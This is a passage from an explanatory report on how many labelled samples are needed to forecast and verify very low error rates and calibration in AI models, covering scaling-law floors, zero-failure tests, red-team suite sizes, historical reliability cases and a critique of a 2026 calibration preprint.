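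Real fits have the same problem. Lourie and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fitted a scaling law for loss to separate samples of training runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. The team also compared two designs that differ in where they place normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a steady range. The design that was worse in the tested range eventually overtook the other when each had its own floor, but never when they shared one. They conclude that nobody should rely on an estimated floor until the curve has begun to flatten.

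### What sets the floor

Krajewski and colleagues refitted their law with an extra constant, E, giving −log Q = A/C^α + E, which caps accuracy at e^(−E). The fitted cap was 100% on seven of the twelve benchmarks, so those showed no sign of an error floor. The cap was 90.3% on PIQA, 91.2% on HellaSwag and 94.7% on LAMBADA. Predictions for the large held-out models improved on all three, most of all on PIQA, where the average prediction error fell from 1.5 points to 0.2.

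However, a fit can predict better even if its floor is wrong. On WebQS, the average miss fell from 1.7 points to 0.3 with a fitted cap of 51%, which Krajewski and colleagues consider unlikely to be correct. Part of the gain may come from the different fitting procedure they used for this version. On LBPP, the miss roughly halved even though the cap stayed at 100%.

Under the capped law, the error rate on LAMBADA can never fall below 5.3%. With the published constants, the uncapped law reaches that level at about 10²⁶ training operations, roughly five times the outside estimate for GPT-4. A sufficiently large model trained with the same recipe could therefore show which version is wrong.

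If there is a floor, it may come from wrong answer keys, from the task itself or from the way developers trained the model. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, analyses the task's contribution with a quantity called the reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct output before seeing the input, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. In arithmetic the input determines the answer, so the ceiling R* is 1 and the task imposes no floor on error. The ambiguous question about the fare to Newport has a lower R*, but a follow-up question would raise it. For a request to write a moving poem, no extra information could fully determine the right output. R* is a share of uncertainty, not an accuracy, so an R* of 0.9 doesn't imply a 10% error rate.

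A ceiling of 1 also doesn't mean that a particular training method will get there. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, collected results from more than 4,800 image-recognition experiments. In each one, a network first learned from a huge general collection of images and then had to classify images of another kind, often after only a few labelled examples. They related the two error rates by

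e_new = k·(e_general)^a + e_floor

where k and a are fitted constants. On many of the new tasks, accuracy levelled off well below 100%. If ambiguous images were the only cause, the floor would have stayed put when the training changed. Instead it shifted with the general collection, and it usually fell when the network saw more labelled examples of the new task.

Adding parameters, images or training time moved the results along the same curve. On slides of bowel tissue, features from the middle layers of the network worked better than those from the last layers, which suggests that the later layers had learned details of little use for the new task. These are image models from 2021, and the curves plot one error rate against another rather than against compute. Still, they show that an error floor measured with one training recipe may not apply to another.

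### Progress that does not come from size

For the most capable commercial systems, model size has become a poor guide to error rates. Their developers seldom publish parameter counts, so outsiders often can't plot error rates against size. Developers can also reduce errors without making a model larger. They can choose better training text, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They can also let the finished model reason for longer or try several times, which uses more inference compute, the computation needed to produce an answer.

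Krajewski and colleagues measured success on two programming benchmarks, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts worked. The negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of k, and it fell faster for models with more training compute. The chance that all k attempts fail is a different error rate from the chance that a single answer is wrong. A user benefits from the extra attempts only if they can identify a program that works, such as by running each one against tests.

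The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. Someone forecasting from compute alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

Factors other than model size can have a large effect on scores, as they did on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra later reached 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Under the steepest of Krajewski's twelve laws, the one for GSM8K, that improvement would take about 400,000 times the training compute. No developer increased its compute by nearly that much in fourteen months. The calculation is rough, because the exponent comes from school mathematics and the corrections changed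 the test, but it leaves little doubt that most of the gain came from something other than larger training runs.

Training models on the kinds of task that appear in a test can also distort their scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this practice makes scores look more predictable and makes comparisons between older and newer models less reliable. A smooth trend in published scores may partly reflect how much developers prepared their models for the test.

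### Forecasting error rates below 1%

Under the fitted law, cutting the error rate on SciQ from about 7%, the lowest in Krajewski's held-out results, to 0.7% would take about 6,900 times the compute. Krajewski and colleagues tested their predictions over only a 6.7-fold increase. The forecast would also need to be far more precise, because their average miss on SciQ was half a percentage point, which is small relative to an error rate of 7% but large relative to 0.7%.

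A forecaster can reasonably assume that a smooth trend will continue for a few-fold increase in compute if the recipe and the test stay the same. Below a 1% error rate, the power law may continue or errors may level off at an unknown floor, so it is better to work out both cases and treat the one without a floor as optimistic for that recipe. A new recipe could beat both forecasts, so neither gives a lower limit on the error rates of future systems.

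How much this uncertainty matters depends on how precise an estimate the railway company wants. If it wants to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point, 0.05% and 0.52% are practically the same. If it wants to estimate the rate to within half of its value, it needs a margin of 0.025 percentage points for a rate of 0.05% and 0.26 points for a rate of 0.52%, and it can't tell from the tested models which margin it will need.

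## How many labelled samples a low error rate requires

Once the railway company has built its larger ticket model, it can test it directly instead of forecasting its error rate from smaller models. But if mistakes are rare, the clerk may not find any, and the company must then decide how low an error rate it can claim.

### When no mistakes appear

If the true error rate is ε and the questions are independent, each answer is right with probability 1 − ε, and all m answers are right with probability

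P(no mistakes) = (1 − ε)^m

A model that errs 1% of the time has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake, so 100 correct answers in a row are poor evidence that a model's error rate is below 1%. The company can use a zero-failure test, which accepts a system only if it makes no errors in a set number of trials. If the test has 299 questions, a model with an error rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of passing.

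To find the number of trials for any other limit, set (1 − ε)^m equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0, so m ≈ 3/ε. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, after m trials without an error, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/m. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned in 1983 that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero.

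| Limit on the error rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about half as many trials again. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many.

Small tests set only a loose upper limit on the error rate. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot with no failures in 20 trials could still fail up to 13.9% of the time, and one with none in 50 trials up to 5.8%. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), the experimenters made a model's tools fail at random with a chosen probability, so the true rate was known. At probabilities of 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%, none of the 90 sets of 50 trials contained a failure. From one such set, a tester could have claimed a limit of 5.8%, which is 58 to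 580 times the true rate.

If the clerk does find some mistakes, the company can use the Clopper-Pearson bound. For k mistakes in m answers, the 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which k or fewer mistakes would appear only 5% of the time:

P(k or fewer mistakes in m answers, at error rate p) = 0.05

With k = 0, the left-hand side is (1 − p)^m, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), the exact version of the rule of three. For larger k, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k, which software can compute. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use this bound in *CORE-RL* to decide whether to accept control software whose inner workings they cannot inspect. They prefer it to the usual standard-error formula because it holds at least 95% of the time for every sample size and every true rate, if the trials are independent and have the same chance of failure.

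A zero-failure test needs the fewest trials, but it often rejects good systems. Suppose the limit is 1% and the model's true error rate is a fifth of that, 0.2%. The model has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 answers. The company can reduce that risk by asking more questions and deciding in advance to allow a few mistakes.

| Mistakes allowed | Questions needed for a 1% limit | Chance that a model with a 0.2% error rate passes |
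|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 4 | 913 | 96% |

The company has to choose a row before it sees the results. If it starts with 299 questions and moves to the next row whenever a mistake appears, a bad model gets several chances to pass and the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

### Clean results in safety tests

Developers often report that a model gave no harmful answers to a set of red-team prompts, which are requests written to provoke harmful behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the zero-failure formula to eight published test suites. If a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of such prompts, there is a 73.1% chance that it will give none on a suite of 313 prompts. The chance falls to 59.4% with 520 prompts and 12.2% with 2,100, the largest suite in the comparison. Getting it below 5% takes at least 2,995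 prompts.

A model with that harm rate would have a 73.1% chance of a clean result. Estimating how likely a model with a clean result is to have that harm rate would also require knowing how common that rate is among models. Kaur assumed the harm rates rather than measuring them in real models, so the calculation only describes what the suites could detect.

The same suites are large enough for more common harms. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, that supports a claim that the harm rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur recommends reporting that limit, not only the absence of harmful answers.

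Telling a harm rate from one half as large takes more prompts. Suppose a regulator knows that a model's rate is either 0.1% or 0.05% and considers both equally likely. The chance of a clean result on 520 prompts is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so a clean result should lower the regulator's probability for the higher rate from 50% to only about 44%. Shifting the odds tenfold takes a clean result on 4,602 prompts. If approving the worse model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying the better one, Kaur's decision rule requires a hundredfold shift, which takes 9,204.

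### Fixed and proportional tolerance

The number of samples the zero-failure formula requires depends on the limit the company sets, not on the model's true error rate. Passing a 1% limit takes 299 correct answers in a row whether the true rate is 0.5% or 0.001%, though the better model is much more likely to pass. The company needs more labelled samples only if it lowers the limit as its models improve.

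For estimating an error rate, the number of labels depends on both the rate and the tolerance δ. To make 1.96 standard errors equal to δ, the tester needs

m = 1.96² · ε(1 − ε) / δ²

Estimating an error rate to within one percentage point takes about 5,200 labels if the rate is 16%, and about 1,800 if it is 5%. At this fixed tolerance, a better model needs fewer labels because nearly all its scores are 0 (correct), so they vary less.

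For a proportional tolerance of r times the error rate, substituting rε for δ gives

m = 1.96² · (1 − ε) / (r²ε)

Because ε is in the denominator, the number of labels needed increases as errors become rarer. Estimating an error rate of 1% to within ±50% of its true value takes about 1,500 labels, and estimating a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision takes about 15,000.

| Error rate | Labels at ±1 percentage point | Labels at ±50% of the rate |
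|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5,200 | 81 |
| 5% | 1,800 | 290 |
| 1% | 380 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | about 300 | 15,000 |
| 0.01% | about 300 | 150,000 |

The last two entries in the middle column come from the zero-failure test. The estimation formula would give 38 and 4 labels, far too few to show that the error rate is within one percentage point of zero.

Multiplying the number of labels in the last column by the error rate gives about 15 mistakes in most rows, and slightly fewer at the top. To estimate a low error rate to within half of its value (±50%), a tester has to see about 15 mistakes, however many labels that takes. For ±10%, the number is about 380. The company's fitted curves predicted error rates anywhere from 0.05% to 0.52%, which would take about 31,000 and 2,900 labels respectively to estimate to ±50%. The company doesn't have to guess which figure applies, because it can keep drawing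 questions until the clerk has found about 15 mistakes.

### Choosing the tolerance

The right tolerance depends on how the company will use the model. The basic relation is

expected failures = uses × ε

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, converted test results into incident counts. Two small models answered the same 90 safety prompts 100 times each. One gave harmful answers 5.36% of the time and the other 1.26%, or about 5,400 and 1,300 incidents per 100,000 uses. Counting unwarranted compliance and gibberish as failures too raised the figures to about 19,500 and 7,800. These forecasts apply only to requests like those in the test, which most chatbot users don't make.

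Estimating ε to within a tolerance of δ leaves the expected number of failures uncertain by δ times the number of uses. If the railway company answers 100,000 questions a year, a tolerance of one percentage point leaves it uncertain by 1,000 wrong answers, whether the error rate is 16% or 5%. If its staff can handle 1,000 extra complaints, this fixed tolerance is good enough, and each model with a lower error rate takes fewer labels to check.

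But companies often give a more reliable system more work. Suppose the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the company responds by sending the model a million questions a year instead of 100,000. It still expects 1,000 wrong answers a year. To estimate that number to within 500, it now has to know the error rate to within 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.5, which raises the number of labels needed from 1,500 to 15,000. In both cases the clerk checks about 1.5% of the year's answers.

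Higher stakes have the same effect as higher volume. If the company lets the better model approve refunds that are ten times as large, each mistake costs ten times as much, so the tolerated error rate must again fall to a tenth to keep the same margin on the total loss.

A proportional tolerance also suits testing whether a new model is better than an old one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. The same formula gives about 37,000 for a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%.

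### How labels grow with model size

If errors follow a power law without a floor, the number of labels does too. For small ε, a tolerance of ±50% takes about 15.4/ε labels. Substituting ε = c·N^(−α) gives

m ≈ (15.4/c) · N^α

The number of labels required grows as N^α, where α is the exponent from the power law. Wang derives a lower bound that grows at the same rate for checking calibration under a proportional tolerance. At a fixed tolerance, the number of labels needed to estimate an error rate falls roughly as N^(−α) until it reaches the few hundred that a zero-failure test requires.

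| Growth in parameters | Growth in labels, α = 0.22 | α = 0.34 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.8 times | 4.8 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.6 times | 10 times | 32 times |

The exponent of 0.22 comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026). A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and flags, for example, false statements or harmful requests. The paper measures how often a probe ranks a random pair of examples, one from each category, in the wrong order. For probes that detect false statements, this error fell from 0.18 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 on one with 72 billion, roughly following a power law. In another model family, each doubling of size multiplied the error by 0.79, which gives an exponent of 0.34. Across all five families, the exponents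 ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4.

Probe error measures how easily a model's internal activity can be read, and a model that is easy to read could still give wrong answers. However, the exponents for probe error are similar to those for models' own errors. Chu's experiments found 0.34 and 0.36 for the latter, and Krajewski's median was about 0.37 after conversion from compute to parameters. Wang assumes an exponent of 0.5, but few of the measured exponents are that high.

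In every column of the table, the number of labels required grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Training compute grows faster than the number of parameters, because developers usually increase the training text as well. A model with ten times the parameters then takes about 100 times the compute but at most 3.2 times the labels. If the price of a label stays the same, the cost of checking the error rate falls relative to the cost of building the model.

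An error floor would stop the growth in the number of labels needed. With a floor of 0.5%, the company would never need more than about 3,100 labels to estimate the error rate to within ±50% of its value. Improvements that don't come from size can raise the number faster than the table suggests, because it depends only on ε. If a training method cuts the error rate tenfold without adding parameters, estimating it with the same proportional precision takes ten times as many labels.

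### Earlier cases in software and driving

Engineers who certify aircraft and industrial systems have long worked with much lower limits. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system at that limit would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, a zero-failure test would take about three times as long.

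Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from a program's record of improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of those rates implied that the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 repairs. But later faults would appear so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Similarly, engineers can use a scaling law to forecast a very low error rate, but confirming it still takes the full number of trials.

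Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a tester can run many questions at once and doesn't have to wait for passengers to ask them. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day in service, but takes a tenth of a second to test, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. They also pointed out that someone has to determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

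*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) addresses the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements for fewer than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the work. A clean test record is little help in showing that a system meets such a requirement. Suppose a tester initially considers every error rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, then sees m clean trials. The probability that the next m trials will also be clean is (m + 1)/(2m + 1), or about one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give about even odds of another thousand, and very little assurance about a billion.

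Kalra and Paddock made the corresponding calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Safer cars would have to drive even further for this estimate, because the 20% is relative to their own death rate, but the 275 million miles would not increase because it is based on the human rate.

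Many uses of language models don't need error rates nearly this low. Verifying a limit of one error in 1,000 takes 3,000 answers with no errors, which a few clerks could check in a week or two at a couple of minutes each.

### What breaks the arithmetic

All of these numbers assume independent trials. Dependent ones carry less information, as Miller and Qiu found when several questions shared a passage or a template. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by

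1 + (g − 1)ρ

where g is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 variants of each prompt and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 prompts for a 0.1% limit become roughly 10,000. The correction is approximate, but dependence of this kind always makes a clean result more likely for a given harm rate.

Repeated answers to the same prompt are an extreme case. Broadwater's 9,000 answers per model give a good estimate of the failure rate on those 90 prompts, but 90 prompts are a small sample of all the requests that people might make. Developers' reports can leave it unclear whether they sampled prompts or answers. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which produced a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts. That gives a range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can lead to a harmful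 answer. But the testers collected five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't tell from the report how often a user would receive one.

The test questions may also differ from the questions that people really ask. Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use the operational profile, and they draw their tests from it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes this practice as established for conventional software but still at an early stage for machine learning. Kaur compared two popular red-team suites with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, prompts within the suites scored about 0.18 with each other but only 0.06 with the real queries. This gap matters less for predicting deliberate attacks, which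 the suites are meant to imitate, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

More labels don't fix a test that leaves out a type of question passengers ask. Suppose 10% of their questions concern missed connections and the test contains none. If the model answers 299 other questions correctly, its error rate on those other questions is below 1% with 95% confidence. Its overall error rate could still be almost 11%, because it might get every question about missed connections wrong. Even a million correct answers to the other questions would only lower that upper limit to about 10%.

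Some users try to make a model fail. If a model fails on 0.1% of requests, someone who sends 1,000 independent requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure. A skilled attacker does better by learning from each reply and concentrating on the kinds of request most likely to cause a failure, so the average error rate on ordinary questions is a poor predictor of the attacker's success.

For this reason Kaur counts a whole attack campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each building on the last reply, has run one trial. But a single campaign can still provide strong evidence. Suppose it breaks 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor.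 A campaign that breaks 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. Testers therefore have to measure their success rate on models they already know to be unsafe or acceptable, and Kaur found that developers hardly ever report it.

The result also depends on how much progress an attacker or an autonomous system keeps after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dangerous four-stage task that testers want to rule out the system completing. They start the system ten times at each stage, and it fails all 40 times. If every failure in real use sends it back to the beginning, testers can claim with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If it keeps the stages it has already passed, they can claim this for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that its chance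 of passing a stage is never higher in real use than in the test, which the 40 failures cannot establish.

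## The "verification tax" on calibration

The tests described so far count mistakes, but they do not check whether a passenger can trust the ticket model when its stated confidence in an answer is 95%. Wang argues that this check becomes much harder as errors become rare, and he calls the added difficulty a verification tax. He posted his preprint alone in April 2026 as an independent researcher, and no journal or conference had refereed it. The central formula is useful, but several conclusions he draws from it don't follow, and some tables contain mistakes.

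### Binned calibration error

Suppose a model attaches a confidence p, between 0 and 1, to every answer. The calibration gap at p is

Δ(p) = (share of answers at confidence p that are right) − p

A negative gap means overconfidence. Calibration error averages these gaps, ignoring their signs. With the answers grouped by confidence into B bins, the formula is

binned calibration error = Σ (m_b/m) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

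where m_b is the number of answers in bin b. The 3.5 points calculated earlier for the ticket model came from this formula with two bins.

Binning can hide miscalibration. If a model is 5 points overconfident in the upper half of a bin and 5 points underconfident in the lower half, the two errors cancel and the bin looks perfectly calibrated. Narrower bins reduce this problem, but each holds fewer answers, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is noisier. Because the metric uses the absolute value of each gap, this noise counts as miscalibration. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model errs 16% of the time and 1,000 of its answers are spread evenly over ten bins, the gap in each bin has a standard error of about 3.7 points, and the model will appear miscalibrated by about 2.9 points on average.

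To limit how much can cancel inside a bin, Wang assumes that the gap changes gradually with confidence:

|Δ(p₁) − Δ(p₂)| ≤ L·|p₁ − p₂|

L is called the Lipschitz constant. With L = 1, the gap at 90% confidence can differ from the gap at 80% by at most 10 points. Without a limit like this, the gap could swing back and forth inside even the narrowest bin, and no amount of data would rule that out.

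### Detecting a gap and measuring it

The easier task is to detect that a model is miscalibrated at all. Suppose a model always states a confidence of 1 − ε, and the tester wants to know whether it is right that often or δ less often. The observed accuracy has a standard error of about √(ε/m), so the tester can't tell the two cases apart unless δ is larger than that. Detection therefore takes about

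m = ε/δ²

labelled samples. Wang proves a version of this bound in which no method can bring the average error, in the worst case, below about 0.18·√(ε/m). The argument is standard and sound.

Measuring the calibration error is harder, because the tester doesn't know the shape of the gap. With B bins of equal width, the gap can vary by at most L/B within a bin, so cancellation can hide at most about that much. If the answers are spread evenly, each bin holds m/B of them, and the noise in its gap is about √(εB/m). More bins shrink the first error and enlarge the second. They are equal when

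B = (L²m/ε)^(1/3)

and each is then

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Wang calls this the verification floor. Setting it equal to the tolerance δ and solving for m gives

m = Lε/δ³

Halving the tolerance therefore takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for detection. These formulas leave out constant factors (the two errors together come to twice the floor, for example), so they are better for comparing cases than for setting an exact sample size.

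For Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Wang measured an error rate of 16% on MMLU and estimated L at 1.4. With 14,042 questions, the best number of bins is about 56 and the floor is 2.5 points. The detection formula gives 0.34 points for the same data.

### The answer depends on the tolerance

Wang considers verification meaningful only if the tolerance δ is about as small as the error rate ε. Setting δ = ε gives 1/ε labels for detection and L/ε² for estimation. If the error rate falls with model size as N^(−α), the number of labels grows as N^α for detection and N^(2α) for estimation. Wang summarizes this by saying that capability and verifiability scale with the same exponent in opposite directions, but his formulas support that only for detection. The exponent for estimation is twice as large.

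The table below uses L = 1 and sets the missing constants to 1.

| Error rate | Detecting a gap as large as the error rate | Estimating to within the error rate | Estimating to within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 6 | 39 | 160,000 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

At a fixed tolerance of one percentage point, better models need fewer labels. An appendix table in the preprint also shows this, with the number of labels needed for estimation falling from 200,000 at a 20% error rate to 10,000 at 1%. Better models are therefore harder to audit only when the tolerance shrinks in proportion to the error rate, as was also true for measuring error rates.

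There is a good argument for the proportional tolerance. A model that is right 99.9% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, because its confidence can't exceed 100%. With a tolerance of one point, the test would miss any overconfidence such a model could have and could detect only underconfidence. Anyone who cares about overconfidence has to tighten the tolerance as models improve, or accept the error rate itself as a sufficient limit on it.

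### A gradual phase transition

When δ = ε, the detection formula implies a threshold at m·ε ≈ 1, where the sample is just large enough to contain about one mistake. Wang describes a sharp phase transition at this threshold, below which no method can detect miscalibration.

The threshold is much like the rule of three, and it isn't sharp. Suppose a model always claims to be 99% sure, and a tester has to decide whether it errs 1% or 2% of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. The best possible rule gets this right 54% of the time with 10 labels, 67% with 100 and 91% with 1,000. The tester's accuracy improves steadily as m·ε goes from 0.1 to 10.

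The limit also applies only to gaps between stated confidence and accuracy that are about as small as the error rate. If a model claims to be 60% sure but is right 99% of the time, a dozen answers will usually reveal the gap, even though m·ε is only 0.12. A model that was right 60% of the time would get all twelve right only 0.2% of the time.

### Checking the lower bound

The derivation with bins gives an upper bound, because it describes a method that achieves the cube-root rate. To call that rate a law, Wang also has to show that no other method can do better. He offers three arguments.

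In the shortest argument, the gap is either +h or −h in each bin, and the tester has to work out the sign in each bin. But every one of these patterns has a calibration error of exactly h, so a tester could report h without looking at any labels. The argument therefore limits how well someone can recover the pattern, but doesn't limit how well they can estimate the calibration error. The patterns also jump at the bin edges, which violates the Lipschitz assumption.

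A longer argument takes a better approach, constructing two families of gaps that have different calibration errors but produce almost identical data. This works only if the calibration errors differ by about (Lε/m)^(1/3). In the proof as written, substituting the later formulas into the earlier ones cancels the number of bins, and the difference comes out at about √(ε/m), which is just the detection bound again.

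The remaining argument relies on an established theorem from Lepski, Nemirovski and Spokoiny (1999), *On estimation of the Lr norm of a regression function*. They studied how well a statistician can estimate the average absolute value of an unknown function from noisy observations. The calibration error is such an average, with the gap as the function. In their idealised model, Gaussian white noise, n measures the amount of data, and Wang sets n = m/ε. For Lipschitz functions, their lower bound falls as n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. This supports the cube root in m, at least for large samples. But as Wang acknowledges, the translation from right-or-wrong labels to white noise requires m to grow while ε stays fixed. It therefore doesn't settle what happens when ε itself becomes small, and he presents the dependence on ε as the new part of his result.

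The logarithmic factors also matter for Wang's conjecture that the best possible rate is exactly (Lε/m)^(1/3), with no logarithm. He says the question has been open since 1999, but the 1999 paper by Lepski and colleagues already contains a result against the conjecture in the white-noise model. They constructed an estimator whose error falls as (n log n)^(−1/3), which is slightly faster than n^(−1/3). They also reported that Korostelev had announced the rate without a logarithm in 1990, but that his proof had a gap and the result was wrong.

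Their improvement comes from how they handle the absolute value's corner at zero, where noise inflates the binned estimate. They replaced the absolute value with a sum of cosines, a smooth curve that can be estimated without that bias, much as Han, Jiao and Mukherjee (2017) used polynomials near zero in *On Estimation of $L_r$-Norms in Gaussian White Noise Models*. They also proved that no method can beat (n log n)^(−1/3) over a slightly larger class of functions. For the original class, the lower bound falls short by a logarithmic factor, but they consider the faster rate very likely to be optimal there too. For MMLU and a 16% error rate, the cube root of the logarithm is about 2.2, so the improvement could matter in practice, depending on constants that these theorems don't provide.

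The simple formula for detection assumes that the gap is the same everywhere, as it was in the two-case example. When the gap is a Lipschitz function of unknown shape, Han and colleagues give n^(−2/5) as the smallest root-mean-square size that a test can reliably tell from zero. With n = m/ε, detecting a gap of size δ then takes about ε/δ^2.5 labels. For a 5% error rate and a gap of 2 points, that is roughly 900 labels, compared with 125 for a constant gap. Wang claims that a small multiple of 1/ε labels is enough for detection, but his derivation covers only the constant gap.

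### When errors are rare, confidences bunch together

The lower bound assumes that a model's confidences concentrate in a band around 1 − ε. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the band can't extend more than ε above its centre. If the band is symmetrical, as in Wang's proof, it gets narrower as the model improves, but the proof treats its width as a constant.

This makes a large difference when errors are rare. Suppose a model errs 0.1% of the time and its confidences all lie between 99.8% and 100%. With L = 1, the gap can vary by at most 0.2 points over that range, so the tester can ignore bins and compare the average confidence with the accuracy. Before sampling error, this gives the calibration error to within 0.1 points, whatever shape the gap has. About 15,000 labels would measure the accuracy to within 0.05 points, while the formula L/ε² gives a million labels.

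Real confidences have a tail of less certain answers that need their own bins, but the tail can't be large. If the average confidence is 99.9%, at most one answer in ten can have a confidence below 99%. For a reasonably well-calibrated model, the number of labels needed under a proportional tolerance should therefore grow much more like 1/ε than 1/ε². The growth for estimation would then be about N^α again, matching the slogan.

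### The tested models are easier than the worst case

The cube-root rate describes the worst case, in which the gap changes sign many times. In Wang's simulations, the error of the binned estimate approached that rate only as he made the gap cross zero more often. The real models he tested on MMLU were very different from this case. He took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters, and most of those confidences were close to 100%.

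| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Binned calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 84.0% | 12 points | 11.8 points |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 98% | 83.5% | 14.5 points | 14.3 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 72.7% | 26 points | 26.2 points |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, the gaps between its confidence and accuracy don't cancel when averaged, so its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. The last two columns agree to within rounding, so these models are overconfident at almost every confidence level. To measure their calibration error, a tester mainly has to measure their accuracy. For the 405B model, accuracy has a 95% margin of about 0.6 points. When Wang recalculated the calibration error on randomly resampled questions, it ranged from 11.3 to 12.4 points. That is also a margin of about 0.6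 points, roughly a quarter of his 2.5-point floor.

A tester who relied on the floor would therefore dismiss a real difference. The 405B model and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next differ by 2.5 points in calibration error, which is no larger than their floors of 2.5 and 3.1 points. But the difference is more than five standard errors when judged by ordinary sampling error.

Sign changes are more likely in an already calibrated model, because its remaining gaps are close to zero. Wang opens with such a case. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported a calibration error of 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, after temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidences with a single fitted number. If a network misclassifies a quarter of the 10,000 test images, the floor with L = 1 is 2.9 points, and the reported 1.2 would be indistinguishable from noise.

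But one of the preprint's appendices covers temperature scaling separately. If the only remaining miscalibration comes from a slightly wrong temperature, the gap has a known shape, and working through the appendix's approximations gives an error of about √(ε/m), or 0.5 points in this example. A result of 1.2 points could then be real, depending on how well a single temperature can correct the network's confidences, which can't be determined from the sample size alone.

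### The verification horizon

Wang also claims that today's large models have passed a verification horizon, beyond which the floor is higher than the error rate and existing test sets are too small to verify calibration meaningfully. For a test set of M labelled samples, the floor stays below the error rate as long as

ε > √(L/M)

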